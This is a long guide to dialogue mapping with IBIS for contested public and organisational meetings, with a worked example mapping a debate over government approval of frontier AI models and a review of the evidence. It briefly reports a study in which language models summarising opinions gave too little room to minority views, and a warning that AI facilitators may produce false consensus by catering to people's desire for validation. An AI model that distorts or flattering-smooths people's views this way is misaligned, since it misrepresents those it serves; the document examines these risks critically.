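### What the shared display should change

People in meetings repeat themselves partly because they can't tell whether anyone has taken in what they said. When a point is on the display in words the speaker has approved, the speaker has less reason to repeat it, and everyone else can see when they do. Users of dialogue mapping report that it reduces repetition and digression in the right conditions.

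The display should also lead people to address the map instead of each other. When the librarian answers the councillor across a table, she is contradicting a colleague in public. With a map in front of them, she can look at "Close it" and give a reason against it. The node has no name on it, so the councillor can drop the idea without publicly backing down. This depends partly on the mapper asking questions like "What are the arguments against closing?" rather than "What do you say to that, councillor?", which turns people back toward each other.

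When a map leaves names off, one person who is good at thinking of objections can produce six cons, and later readers may take them for the view of six people. Where the parties represent organisations, it can also matter a great deal who holds which position, and nobody can explain another party's view without knowing what it is. In that kind of meeting, the mapper might add initials if the people concerned agree, and accept that those people will then find it harder to change their minds.

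A shared display also leads to disputes over wording, because some participants will lobby for particular words once they realise that the map is the record. The mapper can usually give each side its own node in its own words. Questions are harder to word because both sides have to answer the same one. If they can't agree on the wording, they may be asking two different questions, and the mapper can write down both.

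### Handling difficult contributions

When a speaker makes the same point for the third time, the mapper can show them where it is on the map and ask what it leaves out. Often something is missing, and adding it ends the repetition. If nothing is missing, the speaker may feel that the point deserves more weight. IBIS has no way to show weight, but the mapper can attach a question such as "How much should loneliness count against the cost of the roof?" for others to answer. Adding a duplicate node would reward persistence and make the map harder to read.

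Personal attacks often contain an argument about an idea. Suppose a resident tells a councillor, "You only want it closed so your developer friends can have the site." The mapper can attach the question "Who would gain from a sale?" to the idea of selling and ask the resident whether that covers the point. This shifts attention from the councillor to the proposal, but the mapper mustn't use the rewording to hide the accusation. If the resident has evidence of a conflict of interest, the group needs to hear it, and the council may have to investigate it outside the meeting. The mapper leaves an insult with no argument in it off the map, and the chair should deal with it.

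Another resident may object to the opening question itself, asking why everyone is discussing one library when the council spends so much on consultants. This objection is relevant because any wicked problem can look like a symptom of a bigger one, and the resident may be right that this one is. The mapper writes "How should the council save money?" above the opening question and asks which question the group wants to work on that evening. If most people choose the library, the wider question stays on the map for another day. If several people prefer the wider question, the mapper chose the wrong opening question and should say so.

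People come to understand a problem partly by trying to solve it, so a mapper has no reason to scold them for proposing solutions early, as chairs often do. When somebody says of the library, "Just move it into the school", the mapper writes that down as an idea and asks what it would achieve. The answer might be that the school has a sound roof, or that children would use the library more, and these suggest different views of what the problem is. An early solution becomes a problem if the speaker goes on to details such as opening hours and where to put the entrance. The mapper can record those as questions beneath the idea, then return to the opening question and ask whether anyone has another answer.

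A map has grown too large when the people at the back can no longer read it. The mapper can move a big branch to its own map and leave a link in its place, which Compendium allows, or photograph a crowded whiteboard and start a clean one for the branch under discussion. Shrinking the text only hides the problem. The group has to choose which branch to follow, and the mapper can help by asking which open question's answer would most affect their decision. The mapper shouldn't delete anything to make room, because whoever contributed it will notice.

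### Recording a decision

The group makes the decision in whatever way it normally does, by vote, by general agreement, or by leaving it to the person in charge. Counting pros and cons would be a mistake, because trivial and decisive arguments look the same on the map. Once the group has decided, the mapper marks the chosen idea, for which Compendium has a special type of node, and adds who decided, when, and on what conditions. "Repair it, if the roof costs less than £150,000" is a different decision from "Repair it". The rejected ideas stay on the map with their arguments. Noble and Rittel valued this in IBIS because it lets outsiders as well as participants trace how a group reached its decision.

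Before any vote, the mapper should read out the exact wording and ask for objections. A facilitator in Baltimore did something similar when the group was nearing agreement on involving community partners, asking anyone with concerns to describe them instead of going straight to a show of hands.

Chicago's last session went less well. A facilitator gave a long speech summing up what the groups had in common, covering town halls, advisory boards, counselling and the age at which minors might consent. The facilitator had invited people to add nuances afterwards, but the session ended soon after the speech, before anyone could. A mapper could easily make the same mistake by leaving the decision until the final five minutes. It is safer to stop taking new points a quarter of an hour before the end and ask a participant to say what the group has decided. Chicago's participants could clearly have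 done this, since volunteers had fully reported their small groups' conclusions earlier in the session.

Many meetings won't reach a decision, and the map should show which questions remain open. The councillor and the resident may still disagree about what a library is for, and more information won't settle that. But somebody can get a quotation for the roof, so the mapper writes a name and a date beside the question of its cost.

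### Carrying the map to the next meeting

The mapper should send the map to everyone who took part within a day or two, while they can still remember what they said, and ask for corrections. Many people will find an indented outline easier to read than a diagram. The mapper can fix spelling and untangle lines, but any change to the wording or position of a node needs the speaker's approval. Keeping the version that was on the screen when the meeting ended helps if somebody later disputes a change.

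A councillor reading the map a month later won't understand labels like "Roof" or "The Tuesday problem", which make sense only to people who heard the discussion. Whole phrases take longer to type, but they are the main thing that makes a map usable by anyone who wasn't there.

The next meeting can begin with the map instead of minutes. The mapper reads out the opening question and any decisions, and the people who took away factual questions report what they found. If the roofer has quoted £120,000, the mapper records that answer and asks whether it changes anyone's view of repairing the building. Newcomers should get a chance to say what is missing before the discussion moves on. Otherwise they will keep interrupting to raise it, and the others will feel they are starting again.

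### When the mapper is the problem

A mapper may be biased without knowing it, since people find it easier to summarise views they share. A biased mapper keeps one side's vivid wording but paraphrases the other side flatly. They record objections to the favoured idea as questions for later, but objections to its rivals as cons. People on the disfavoured side keep asking for corrections, or give up asking. The quickest remedy is to invite whoever looks least happy to go through the map aloud and change whatever misrepresents them. If that doesn't help, someone else should take over the mapping.

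Someone can also check for facilitator bias after the session. In *Assessing Facilitator Fidelity to Principles of Public Deliberation*, Draucker, Carrión and colleagues (2023) describe doing this for the facilitators in their own project. Two people who had not facilitated read the transcripts and separately marked each relevant remark as consistent or inconsistent with one of six principles, such as equal participation, then settled their differences. Across the four cities, they judged 219 of 735 remarks (30%) inconsistent. They did not assess the effects of these remarks, so the figure doesn't show how many did harm.

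After a mapping session, the two readers could compare a recording with the finished map, mark each contribution that the mapper left out or altered, and check whether one side was affected more than the other. This would take hours, so it makes most sense when the mapper is new or the participants already distrust the organisers.

Slowness is easier to spot. Speakers start dictating, stop and wait, or carry on without the mapper until the map is ten minutes behind the conversation and nobody is looking at it. The mapper should then ask for a pause, catch up, and go through the new nodes with the group. It also helps to write first and sort later, and to have a second person note anything the mapper misses. Practising on recordings of old meetings is a simple way to get faster.

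Software can take over some of the writing. D-Agree, an online discussion platform, already sorts people's comments into issues, ideas, pros and cons as they post. The risk is that software leaves out some people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised opinions from 3,000 people on ten public questions, and found that the models consistently gave too little room to minority views. The order in which the models received the opinions also affected the results. These were 2025 models working from written opinions, so newer ones may do better, and people left out in a live meeting could object on the spot, but only if somebody asks them. Software could reasonably draft the nodes while a human mapper checks them with the speakers.

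### False neatness

Any discussion that a mapper records in correct IBIS will look orderly, however confused it was, so people may think they have agreed when they haven't. One warning sign is a label so vague that nobody could oppose it, such as "Improve community facilities". Another is an important idea with no cons beneath it, even though people were arguing about it ten minutes earlier.

Facilitators seem especially prone to announcing agreement on a group's behalf. Of the 242 remarks about compromise and consensus in the four-city project, the raters judged 93 inconsistent with the principle, mostly because facilitators stated their own view of what the group agreed on without asking first. That standard is a little harsh for mappers, whose job is to summarise. But mappers summarise one point at a time and check it with the person who made it, whereas no single person can confirm a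 summary of what the whole group thinks.

Software could make this worse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for research on how AI facilitators can represent diverse perspectives without collapsing them into false consensus, and warns that people's apparent desire for validation and to avoid conflict may work against that goal. Human mappers feel the same pressure late in an evening session, when everyone wants to go home.

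The mapper can make a vague agreement specific by asking what the council would do first if it adopted "Improve community facilities". The answers will soon show who wants a new roof and who wants a lunch club in the church hall. The mapper can also test for shared understanding by asking each side to explain the other's position.

### Silent participants

A map without names doesn't show who has stayed silent, so someone has to keep count of who speaks rather than rely on the chair's impression. In *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health*, a study of the groups that write health guidance, most members thought that some people dominated the discussion to the exclusion of others, service users in particular. The chairs were more likely to think that everyone had contributed equally.

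The chair or the mapper can ask quiet people what they think. After the first two cities, Draucker's team noticed that some participants weren't engaged and urged the facilitators to invite them in. Remarks encouraging equal participation rose from 9 in Tampa to 59 in Denver and 64 in Chicago, though the groups also differed in size and format. Facilitators occasionally undermined these invitations. One in Denver asked people who hadn't spoken to do so, then added, "if you can't, that is okay". Others asked what people thought and then answered the question themselves. The recommendation is to stop excusing people once they have been asked. This seems right for people who are only hesitant, since they may just need a few more seconds of silence.

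Some people have good reasons to keep quiet, though. A library assistant may not want to contradict the head of the library service in front of the council, even with encouragement. It is better to give everyone a few minutes at the start to write their answers to the opening question on cards, which the mapper collects and enters without names. This also keeps the first speaker from setting the terms for everyone else. The mapper can't check an anonymous card with its author in public, so the mapper should copy the wording exactly.

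### A decision already taken elsewhere

Sometimes a session runs smoothly but makes no difference because the person in charge has already decided. The Consultation Institute's *the case against certainty* complains that this happens in hundreds of British consultations a year. The institute campaigns against the practice, so it has an interest in the number being large, but most people who have attended a few public meetings will recognise the pattern. The decision-maker sends a deputy or meets every new idea with the same objection. In a consultation on closing a library, for example, questions about how to close it get longer answers than questions about whether to, and the sale may already be in next year's budget.

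In Britain, the first of the Gunning principles, which govern lawful public consultation, requires an authority to consult while its proposals are still forming. The Consultation Institute explains that councillors may get into trouble for having a closed mind, but that leaning one way, even publicly, doesn't in itself disqualify them. The same distinction applies to a mapping session. A councillor who wants to close the library belongs in the meeting, and the others should hear why. But if the council has already signed a contract to sell the building, the participants have nothing left to discuss under "What should we do about the Mill Road library?"

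To find out whether the decision is still open, the mapper can ask the person in charge before the meeting what would change their mind. If they can name something, such as a cheaper quote for the library's roof, the mapper should put it on the map early as a question. If they can't, some smaller matter may still be open, such as how to help people who rely on the library after it closes. The mapper can offer to run a session on that, opening with a statement that the closure is settled. If the person in charge still insists on a session about whether to close the library, the mapper should turn the job down.

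## A worked example: should governments approve AI models before release?

By early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether companies should need government approval before releasing their most powerful AI models, so a mapper could still put this to a group as an open question. The discussion below and its four speakers (a legislator, a developer, an open-model advocate and a safety researcher) are invented, but the speakers argue from positions that people took publicly in the American debate of 2026.

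### The dispute in late 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. According to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to these models 30 days before public release. It includes an explicit disclaimer that this is not a licensing system.

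In practice, companies have waited for permission. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch in July. The Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it.

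*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would put firmer oversight into law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, so their disagreement is narrower than a choice between approval and no approval.

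### Twelve turns of talk

The mapper starts with the legislator's question, "Should release need approval?" It is a yes-or-no question, but it is the one people are arguing about.

The legislator speaks first and wants the government to approve each model before release. The legislator says that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and that this failed. Schiff makes the same comparison in the essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The mapper writes "Yes, before each release" as an idea and "Self-regulation failed on social media" as a pro.

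The developer replies that reviews would delay new models, and would prefer that the government block a model only when the danger is imminent. The mapper enters the delay as a con and the alternative as a second idea, "No, but block models that pose an imminent danger". Both points have real counterparts. An earlier version of the June order proposed a 90-day review, which the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* described as longer than an entire product cycle. Even the 30-day review can mean a longer wait for the public, because companies usually share a model with trusted partners before releasing it broadly, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The alternative resembles a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety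 Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The legislator answers that companies already wait for the government under rules the public can't read, whereas a law would at least be public. Five Democratic senators made a similar case in August, in a letter asking for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The mapper adds "The rules would be public" as a pro under approval. To record the remark about waiting, the mapper attaches the question "How much longer than now would companies wait?" to the developer's con and enters the legislator's answer, "Hardly any longer".

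The safety researcher then objects that the developer's alternative might leave officials with less power than they have now, because it would let the government block a model only when the danger was imminent. Hashim (2026) made the same objection to Anthropic's draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The mapper adds a con, "It could make blocking harder than it is now".

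Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The open-model advocate argues that requiring a licence to publish weights might restrict speech, and that a university lab shouldn't face the same rules as a giant company. The mapper asks for these points one at a time. The mapper records the speech point as a con under approval and attaches the question "Are model weights speech?", because Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear. For the point about universities, the mapper adds a new question, "Which models?" The advocate proposes covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cybersecurity Dive reported that threshold in its coverage of a June draft of a broader House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence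 Act.

The researcher objects that danger depends on what a model can do, and that a small developer could publish a dangerous one. Nobody could then take it back, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The mapper asks whether a small developer could do this today. The researcher says probably not, but soon, so the mapper records the con as "A smaller developer may soon publish a dangerous one" and attaches the question "How soon?" The researcher also proposes a public capability threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar public screen, based on computing power or capability, that would tell developers whether they faced review while the detailed tests stayed classified.

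The developer asks who would do the judging, doubts that the government has enough evaluators, and would prefer independent organisations. The doubt is reasonable. According to a document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body in the Commerce Department, had a $15 million appropriation in June. The document proposed raising it to $100 million a year. The mapper writes "Who judges?" with "Independent evaluators" as one answer. The mapper also adds "Government evaluators", which nobody has proposed, so that the objection "The government has too few" has an answer to attach to.

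The advocate points out that companies might pay the independent evaluators, and the mapper records that as a con. Anthropic's draft would permit such payments as long as they didn't depend on the results. That condition would rule out paying for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

The legislator now proposes a test of whether a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures come from the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures. The mapper enters the proposal under a new question, "By what test?"

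The advocate asks what counts as contributing, since a model might only repeat what is already in a library. The advocate also asks whether any test could detect such a risk in advance. The mapper attaches both questions to the legislator's proposal. Under the July text, a model had to "materially contribute" to the harm, but people could still disagree about what is material.

The researcher points out that companies use new models internally before releasing them, and that a model could do harm at that stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups made this argument in a September letter to the Senate, asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as externally. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pressed for new language on containing models,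 as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The mapper writes "What about models used only inside a company?", with "Test them before anyone uses them" as the researcher's idea and "They can do harm before release" as a pro. This question doesn't fit under "Should release need approval?", because it is about models that aren't being released. So the mapper puts a wider question above both, "What should the government do about powerful AI models?", and checks that all four speakers accept it.

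The developer objects that testing before internal use would slow research. The mapper asks whether any gain in safety would be worth the wait, and the developer says it depends on the gain. The mapper adds the objection to the map as a con and attaches the question "How much delay would greater safety justify?"

### The whole map

- Question: What should the government do about powerful AI models?
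  - Question: Should release need approval?
    - Idea: Yes, before each release
      - Pro: Self-regulation failed on social media
      - Pro: The rules would be public
      - Con: It would delay new models
        - Question: How much longer than now would companies wait?
          - Idea: Hardly any longer
      - Con: A licence to publish weights might restrict speech
        - Question: Are model weights speech?
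    - Idea: No, but block models that pose an imminent danger
      - Con: It could make blocking harder than it is now
    - Question: Which models?
      - Idea: Those from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue
        - Con: A smaller developer may soon publish a dangerous one
          - Question: How soon?
      - Idea: Those above a public capability threshold
    - Question: Who judges?
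      - Idea: Independent evaluators
        - Con: The companies may pay them
      - Idea: Government evaluators
        - Con: The government has too few
    - Question: By what test?
      - Idea: Whether a model could contribute to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
        - Question: What counts as contributing?
        - Question: Can tests detect such a risk?
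  - Question: What about models used only inside a company?
    - Idea: Test them before anyone uses them
      - Pro: They can do harm before release
      - Con: It would slow research
        - Question: How much delay would greater safety justify?

The map has 12 questions, 9 ideas and 10 arguments, of which 3 are pros and 7 are cons.

### How the problem changed

The group began with one question and now has to decide which models to cover, who judges them, what test to use, and what to do about models that companies never release. Two people who both support approval could want very different laws. One might want government staff to examine every powerful model, including those from universities. The other might want evaluators paid by the companies to examine models from a handful of large firms. The second law would probably suit the developer better than a strict version of the developer's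 own alternative.

The real bills also differ more on these questions than on the original one. Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organisations for testing, but only MONITOR requires approval. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test models before both internal use and release, and the models would have to meet government standards. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Department suspend internal use when a catastrophe was imminent, under provisional orders that could lapse after about 45 days. A legislator who cares most about accidents inside companies might therefore prefer SAFE to MONITOR, even though MONITOR is the one that formally requires approval.

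### Sorting the open questions

The decisions about coverage, judges and tests each mix several kinds of question, which is partly why people argue about them for so long. The smaller questions that make up each decision are easier to sort by kind.

| Open question | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Can tests detect such a risk? | Fact | Trying the tests on older models whose effects are already known |
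| How much longer than now would companies wait? | Forecast | Records of the current reviews |
| How soon could a smaller developer publish a dangerous model? | Forecast | Measuring how long small developers take to match the leading models |
| What counts as contributing? | Definition | Working through borderline cases |
| Are model weights speech? | Definition | A court ruling, or a law that works either way |
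| How much delay would greater safety justify? | Value | Argument, and then a vote |

The forecast about waiting depends on how long companies wait now, which the government could disclose. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to enforce a request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). If the government released the records, the legislator and the developer could check whether "Hardly any longer" is plausible, though they would still have to guess how a new regulator would behave.

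The forecast about small developers matters because most of the SAFE draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A revenue threshold that covers every dangerous model today might miss several by then. The group could ask the researcher and the advocate to write down separately what they expect small developers to be able to do in 18 months. If their forecasts are close, the dispute over the threshold is about something else, perhaps how much regulation a university should face.

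To define "contributing", the group could compare a model that repeats a published article about a poison with one that corrects a mistake in someone's attempt to make the poison. The advocate might accept that the second model contributes to the harm, and then the group would only need to argue about cases in between.

The question about speech is a legal one that the four speakers can't settle by argument. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not they turn out to be speech. That seems sensible, since the legislator could draft the law without waiting for the courts, and the advocate would get some of the protection of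 a favourable ruling.

No measurement could show that 50 deaths justify blocking a model and 40 don't, even though the figures in the proposed test look like facts. Evaluators might be able to estimate how likely a model is to cause such a disaster, but somebody still has to decide what probability is too high, because the 50 deaths and $1 billion define only the size of the disaster.

### What the map leaves undecided

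The group has not decided whether release should need approval or who would judge the models. The capability threshold has no con beneath it, probably only because nobody has yet tried to say where it should be. The advocate may well object once the threshold covers a model that universities use.

The four speakers did not discuss some parts of the public debate. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas OpenAI's June blueprint would write several state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Each of these issues would need its own question under the wider question at the top of the map, and a limit on growth could matter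 more than anything the speakers discussed.

The legislator and the developer might also still disagree after answering every factual question on the map. If an evaluator can't tell whether a model is dangerous, the legislator would hold it back and the developer would release it. Neither of them said so during the twelve turns, so the mapper should open the next meeting by asking what ought to happen to a model when its tests are inconclusive.

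## What the evidence says about dialogue mapping

Advocates of dialogue mapping claim that it produces better records, better meetings, better mutual understanding and better decisions. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A council discussing the Mill Road library, for example, could produce an excellent map of the arguments but still find the meeting tedious and choose the worse option.

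Nearly all the evidence comes from people who developed the software, ran the sessions or sold the training. Some have been frank about failures, which makes their reports more useful than the usual success story. But they rarely had a second group do the same work without a map, so it is hard to tell what the map contributed.

### Dialogue mapping at work

Some of the earliest reports on computer versions of IBIS come from software teams. *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Burgess Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990) describes one such project. Conklin had already built gIBIS, so he was not a neutral observer. In early field trials, teams found that recording their reasoning while they worked out requirements and designs was useful and helped them communicate. Conklin and colleagues later called the result of one industrial case study of gIBIS a "limited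 success". A case study can't rule out that writing the reasons down in any format would have helped just as much.

The longest case is Southern California Edison, an electricity company. CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems* summarises Conklin's account, in which about 50 people in the company's environmental affairs division used QuestMap and dialogue mapping continuously for ten years. New users found some of QuestMap's features hard to master, and Conklin says such features often cause new collaboration software to fail. The staff's continued use of it despite this difficulty suggests that they found it useful.

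But Conklin was writing about a customer. The *our roots* page on the website of the consultancy CogNexus Group carries praise for the firm from the division's director. A director who likes a method can keep it in use for a long time, whatever the staff think. Conklin's study also set out to explain why the division adopted the software and kept using it, which is a different question from whether the division understood its opponents better or made better decisions about the environment.

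Selvin (2008), in *The paradox of the “practice level” in collaborative design rationale*, gives a less flattering account of another company, NYNEX, a telephone firm that later became part of Verizon. Selvin helped develop Compendium and had good reason to want the method to spread. In 1992 Conklin and others ran a two-day workshop for Selvin's laboratory, using the program that became QuestMap. Staff worked in twos and threes to map their own disagreements about how the laboratory should build on its earlier work. Some people with apparently opposed positions had a breakthrough when they found a larger question that both positions could answer.

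The laboratory then tried to continue over the network, with people adding to shared maps from their own desks. Some maps got few contributions, while others grew so large so quickly that nobody could find where to read or contribute. In some places the pros and cons turned into long chains of "yes it is" and "no it isn't", and hardly anyone found the larger questions that had helped at the workshop. Within a few months, people stopped using the software this way.

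Small meetings with the map on a screen went better, especially when the group took care over each node. Selvin and a colleague, Maarten Sierhuis, began offering such meetings as a service inside the company and over several years worked in hundreds of sessions for dozens of projects. Demand grew until the company had to hire an outside firm and train its consultants in the method.

Yet almost nobody else in the company took it up. Selvin and Sierhuis trained several dozen people in two-day workshops. The trainees typically tried mapping in a meeting or two, fell behind the conversation and gave up. A few used it for one whole project and never again. Outside the company, downloads of Compendium rose from about 3,500 at the end of 2005 to over 40,000 by mid-2008, but Selvin described growth in the number of people mapping live meetings as "somewhere between slow and nonexistent".

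The repeat business suggests that participants found these sessions worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the map was the reason. Selvin and Sierhuis were experienced, attentive outsiders who asked good questions, and they might have been nearly as popular using a flipchart instead.

Kim (2002), in *Rearchitecting a Software Platform*, describes using dialogue mapping on a consulting project for a small online gaming company, despite having little experience with it. Kim found the method extremely valuable and believed it significantly influenced the outcome. This is one consultant's opinion of their own project, but it shows that a novice can complete a project with the method.

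### The formality objection

Critics say most people won't do the sorting and naming that IBIS requires, or can't do it while thinking about the problem. Shipman and Marshall made the general case in their 1999 journal article *Formality Considered Harmful*. As Conklin and colleagues summarise it, many kinds of interactive system had failed in the same way because their designers assumed users would be willing to structure information.

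People who had built such systems often agreed. Fischer and colleagues, who had worked with IBIS and a variant of it, wrote in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) that argumentation "does not naturally serve design" and that somebody has to make it do so. In 1997 Isenmann and Reuter, writing about the HyperIBIS program, asked in their paper's title whether IBIS was a convincing concept but a lousy instrument. A 1994 survey by Simon Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond found that the evidence that the tools were usable or useful was weak relative to the work that had gone into building them. In a 2001 mailing-list exchange, *Semantic Community Web Portal (Formality Harmful)*, a researcher who had studied designers using QOC called Shipman and Marshall's article a great paper and agreed that normal people are reluctant to structure their ideas unless they can clearly see the benefit.

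Recording a discussion often benefits someone other than the person who does the recording. An engineer who stops to record why the team rejected a design, for example, is mostly helping whoever maintains the system years later. In their review of fifteen years of these tools, Buckingham Shum and colleagues accept that nobody will do this reliably out of altruism.

Sorting thoughts into types can also hinder the work. Buckingham Shum (1995) studied designers using QOC and concluded that laying out separate, competing options was inappropriate when they were developing a single complex option in depth. Similarly, a mapper who keeps asking for alternatives could disrupt a committee that has settled on moving the library into the school and is working out how.

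IBIS may have less of this problem than QOC. *Argumentation-based Design Rationale* (Stumpf, 1997) compared the two notations and a third by using each to represent decisions from a document by the computer scientist Fred Brooks about designing a beach house. Stumpf thought QOC pushes designers to lay out many options side by side, whereas IBIS lets them follow one idea in depth. Stumpf did this on paper after the house was built, so the comparison shows what the notations make easy to write down but little about how people would use them under pressure.

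Buckingham Shum and colleagues reply to the formality objection in two main ways. Conklin, Selvin and Sierhuis were among the co-authors, so this is the developers' own defence. First, they say the extra effort is to be expected, because people come to understand a subject better by working to express it within a structure. Second, they say a group can leave most of the effort to a skilled mapper and still benefit during the meeting, because participants can see that the mapper has heard them. They compare Compendium to a musical instrument, which also rewards practice.

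The two replies don't fit together very well. If sorting ideas produces understanding, a mapper who does all the sorting will gain most of it while everyone else watches. The best answer is that participants share the sorting when they argue about whether a node is right. Selvin's experience supports this, since the meetings that went well were the ones in which the whole group fussed over the wording. This answer also implies that a mapper who is fast and accurate enough to need no corrections might help the group less than a slower one.

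The second reply fits what happened at NYNEX, where the method failed when people typed their own nodes and succeeded when somebody ran the session. But live mapping then depends on a mapper who is comfortable with both facilitation and the technical work, and such people are apparently rare. At Bell Atlantic, technical staff did not want to act as facilitators. The Center for Creative Leadership, a training organisation that worked with Selvin's team, had plenty of talented facilitators, but they found the approach too technical and "hyper-rational".

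Buckingham Shum and colleagues say that beginners can map discussions in stable situations by filling in a template of prepared questions, but that contentious, unstructured meetings may need an expert. Contested policy problems produce meetings of the second kind. Software that drafts the nodes might now let less skilled people do the mapping, but reports from the 1990s can't show how much it would help.

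### Online maps against forums

In *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018) compared a conventional online forum with the Deliberatorium, a platform where users add their contributions directly to a shared map of proposals, each with its pros and cons. They asked supporters of a large political party in Italy to discuss how to reform the electoral law. Researchers call the Deliberatorium's map an argument map, but it is much closer to IBIS than to a diagram of premises and a conclusion.

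The forum did better on several measures. It produced more activity and more ideas, and its users rated the quality of the collaboration more highly. Co-author Mark Klein researches the Deliberatorium, so this is not the result the team would have hoped for. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of experiments in public participation, the participants came from an online community of the Italian Democratic Party, and the team had ten moderators. The project had no budget and relied on people giving their time.

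Counting ideas puts the map at a slight disadvantage, because a good map records a proposed change to the electoral law only once, even if twenty people suggest it in twenty separate forum posts. The users' lower opinion of the collaboration is harder to discount. They might have come to like the map more after a few more weeks, but most people who take part in a public consultation will also be using the software for the first time.

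The participants also supported the same party. They could disagree about electoral law, but they had less reason to distrust each other than, say, an AI developer and a campaigner who wants to shut the developer down. Greater distrust might make the structure more useful, or it might make people even less willing to put up with it.

This is fairly good evidence against asking the public to build their own map online, and it is consistent with what happened on NYNEX's network. It is much weaker evidence about dialogue mapping in Conklin's sense, because no mapper listened to the participants and checked the wording as they spoke. In the Singapore forum that Perrault and Zhang studied, moderators built the map, but participants hardly clicked on it. Neither experiment tested a live conversation in front of a shared display.

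### Why students' test scores don't settle it

Teachers also use maps to teach reasoning. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder teach students to draw argument maps, and another teacher used QuestMap in a course on legal argument. These courses are much easier to study than public meetings, because the teacher can test students' critical thinking at the start and end and compare their gains with those of students on a different course.

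If students who spent a term on argument mapping did far better on the test, that would be good evidence that practice in mapping helps people analyse arguments. It would not show that having a mapper draw their dispute would help the councillor and the resident at the Mill Road meeting understand each other better.

The most obvious difference is who draws the maps. The students improve by drawing dozens of maps and having a teacher correct them. At the meeting, the mapper draws the only map, and the councillor and the resident might each contribute six nodes, so there is little reason to expect them to improve as the students do.

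The test questions also have correct answers, because whoever wrote each short passage decided in advance what followed from it. At the meeting, people disagree about what the question is, and each side has left most of its premises unstated. Even people who reason well from the stated premises won't learn what a library means to someone who has gone there every Tuesday since her husband died unless they ask and she tells them.

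Motives also affect how people use reasoning skills. A student loses nothing by admitting that the argument in question 14 is bad, but the councillor, who has told the local paper that the library must close, could use better reasoning skills to find flaws in the residents' case and ignore those in the council's. If both sides did this, their arguments would improve, but the dispute might get worse.

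Finally, individual scores don't measure shared understanding. Two people could both score perfectly and still misdescribe each other's positions.

Good test results would still be useful to anyone who has to judge a written argument, such as an official reading a consultant's report on the library roof, because that task is close to what the students practise.

### How far the evidence supports each claim

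None of these studies is a controlled trial of facilitated dialogue mapping on a policy dispute. In their review, Buckingham Shum and colleagues discussed the evidence that people could learn to map well enough for their colleagues to value the result. They wrote that all of it came from the field and that much of it was anecdotal, from practitioners with no interest in writing research papers. Somebody may have run a trial since then. Such a trial would need to compare a mapper with an equally good facilitator who has no map, because otherwise a good result might only show that facilitators help.

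The claim about records has moderate support. Groups have repeatedly produced detailed maps and used them in ways that ordinary minutes don't allow. A software team at Selvin's company used the method for about two years to manage all its work on a forecasting tool. Staff at a company planning for the Year 2000 computer bug mapped what its experts knew and exported the map as a data flow diagram and a written specification. For a NASA project, developers linked a map to a video of a simulated Mars crew's meeting, so that the scientists supporting the crew could click on an argument and watch the discussion that led to it.

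It is less clear whether the records are worth the effort of making them. *Design rationale* (2008), a survey of research on recording the reasons behind software designs, found that researchers still didn't know after more than thirty years, and that many projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

The records can also be lopsided. Stumpf cites an early finding by Conklin and Begeman that users often discussed and structured uncontroversial items more than the more important controversial ones. Later readers therefore can't reliably judge an issue's importance by the size of its branch. When Stumpf represented the beach house in IBIS, some issues were left half resolved, and only a skilled reader could make sense of the whole network.

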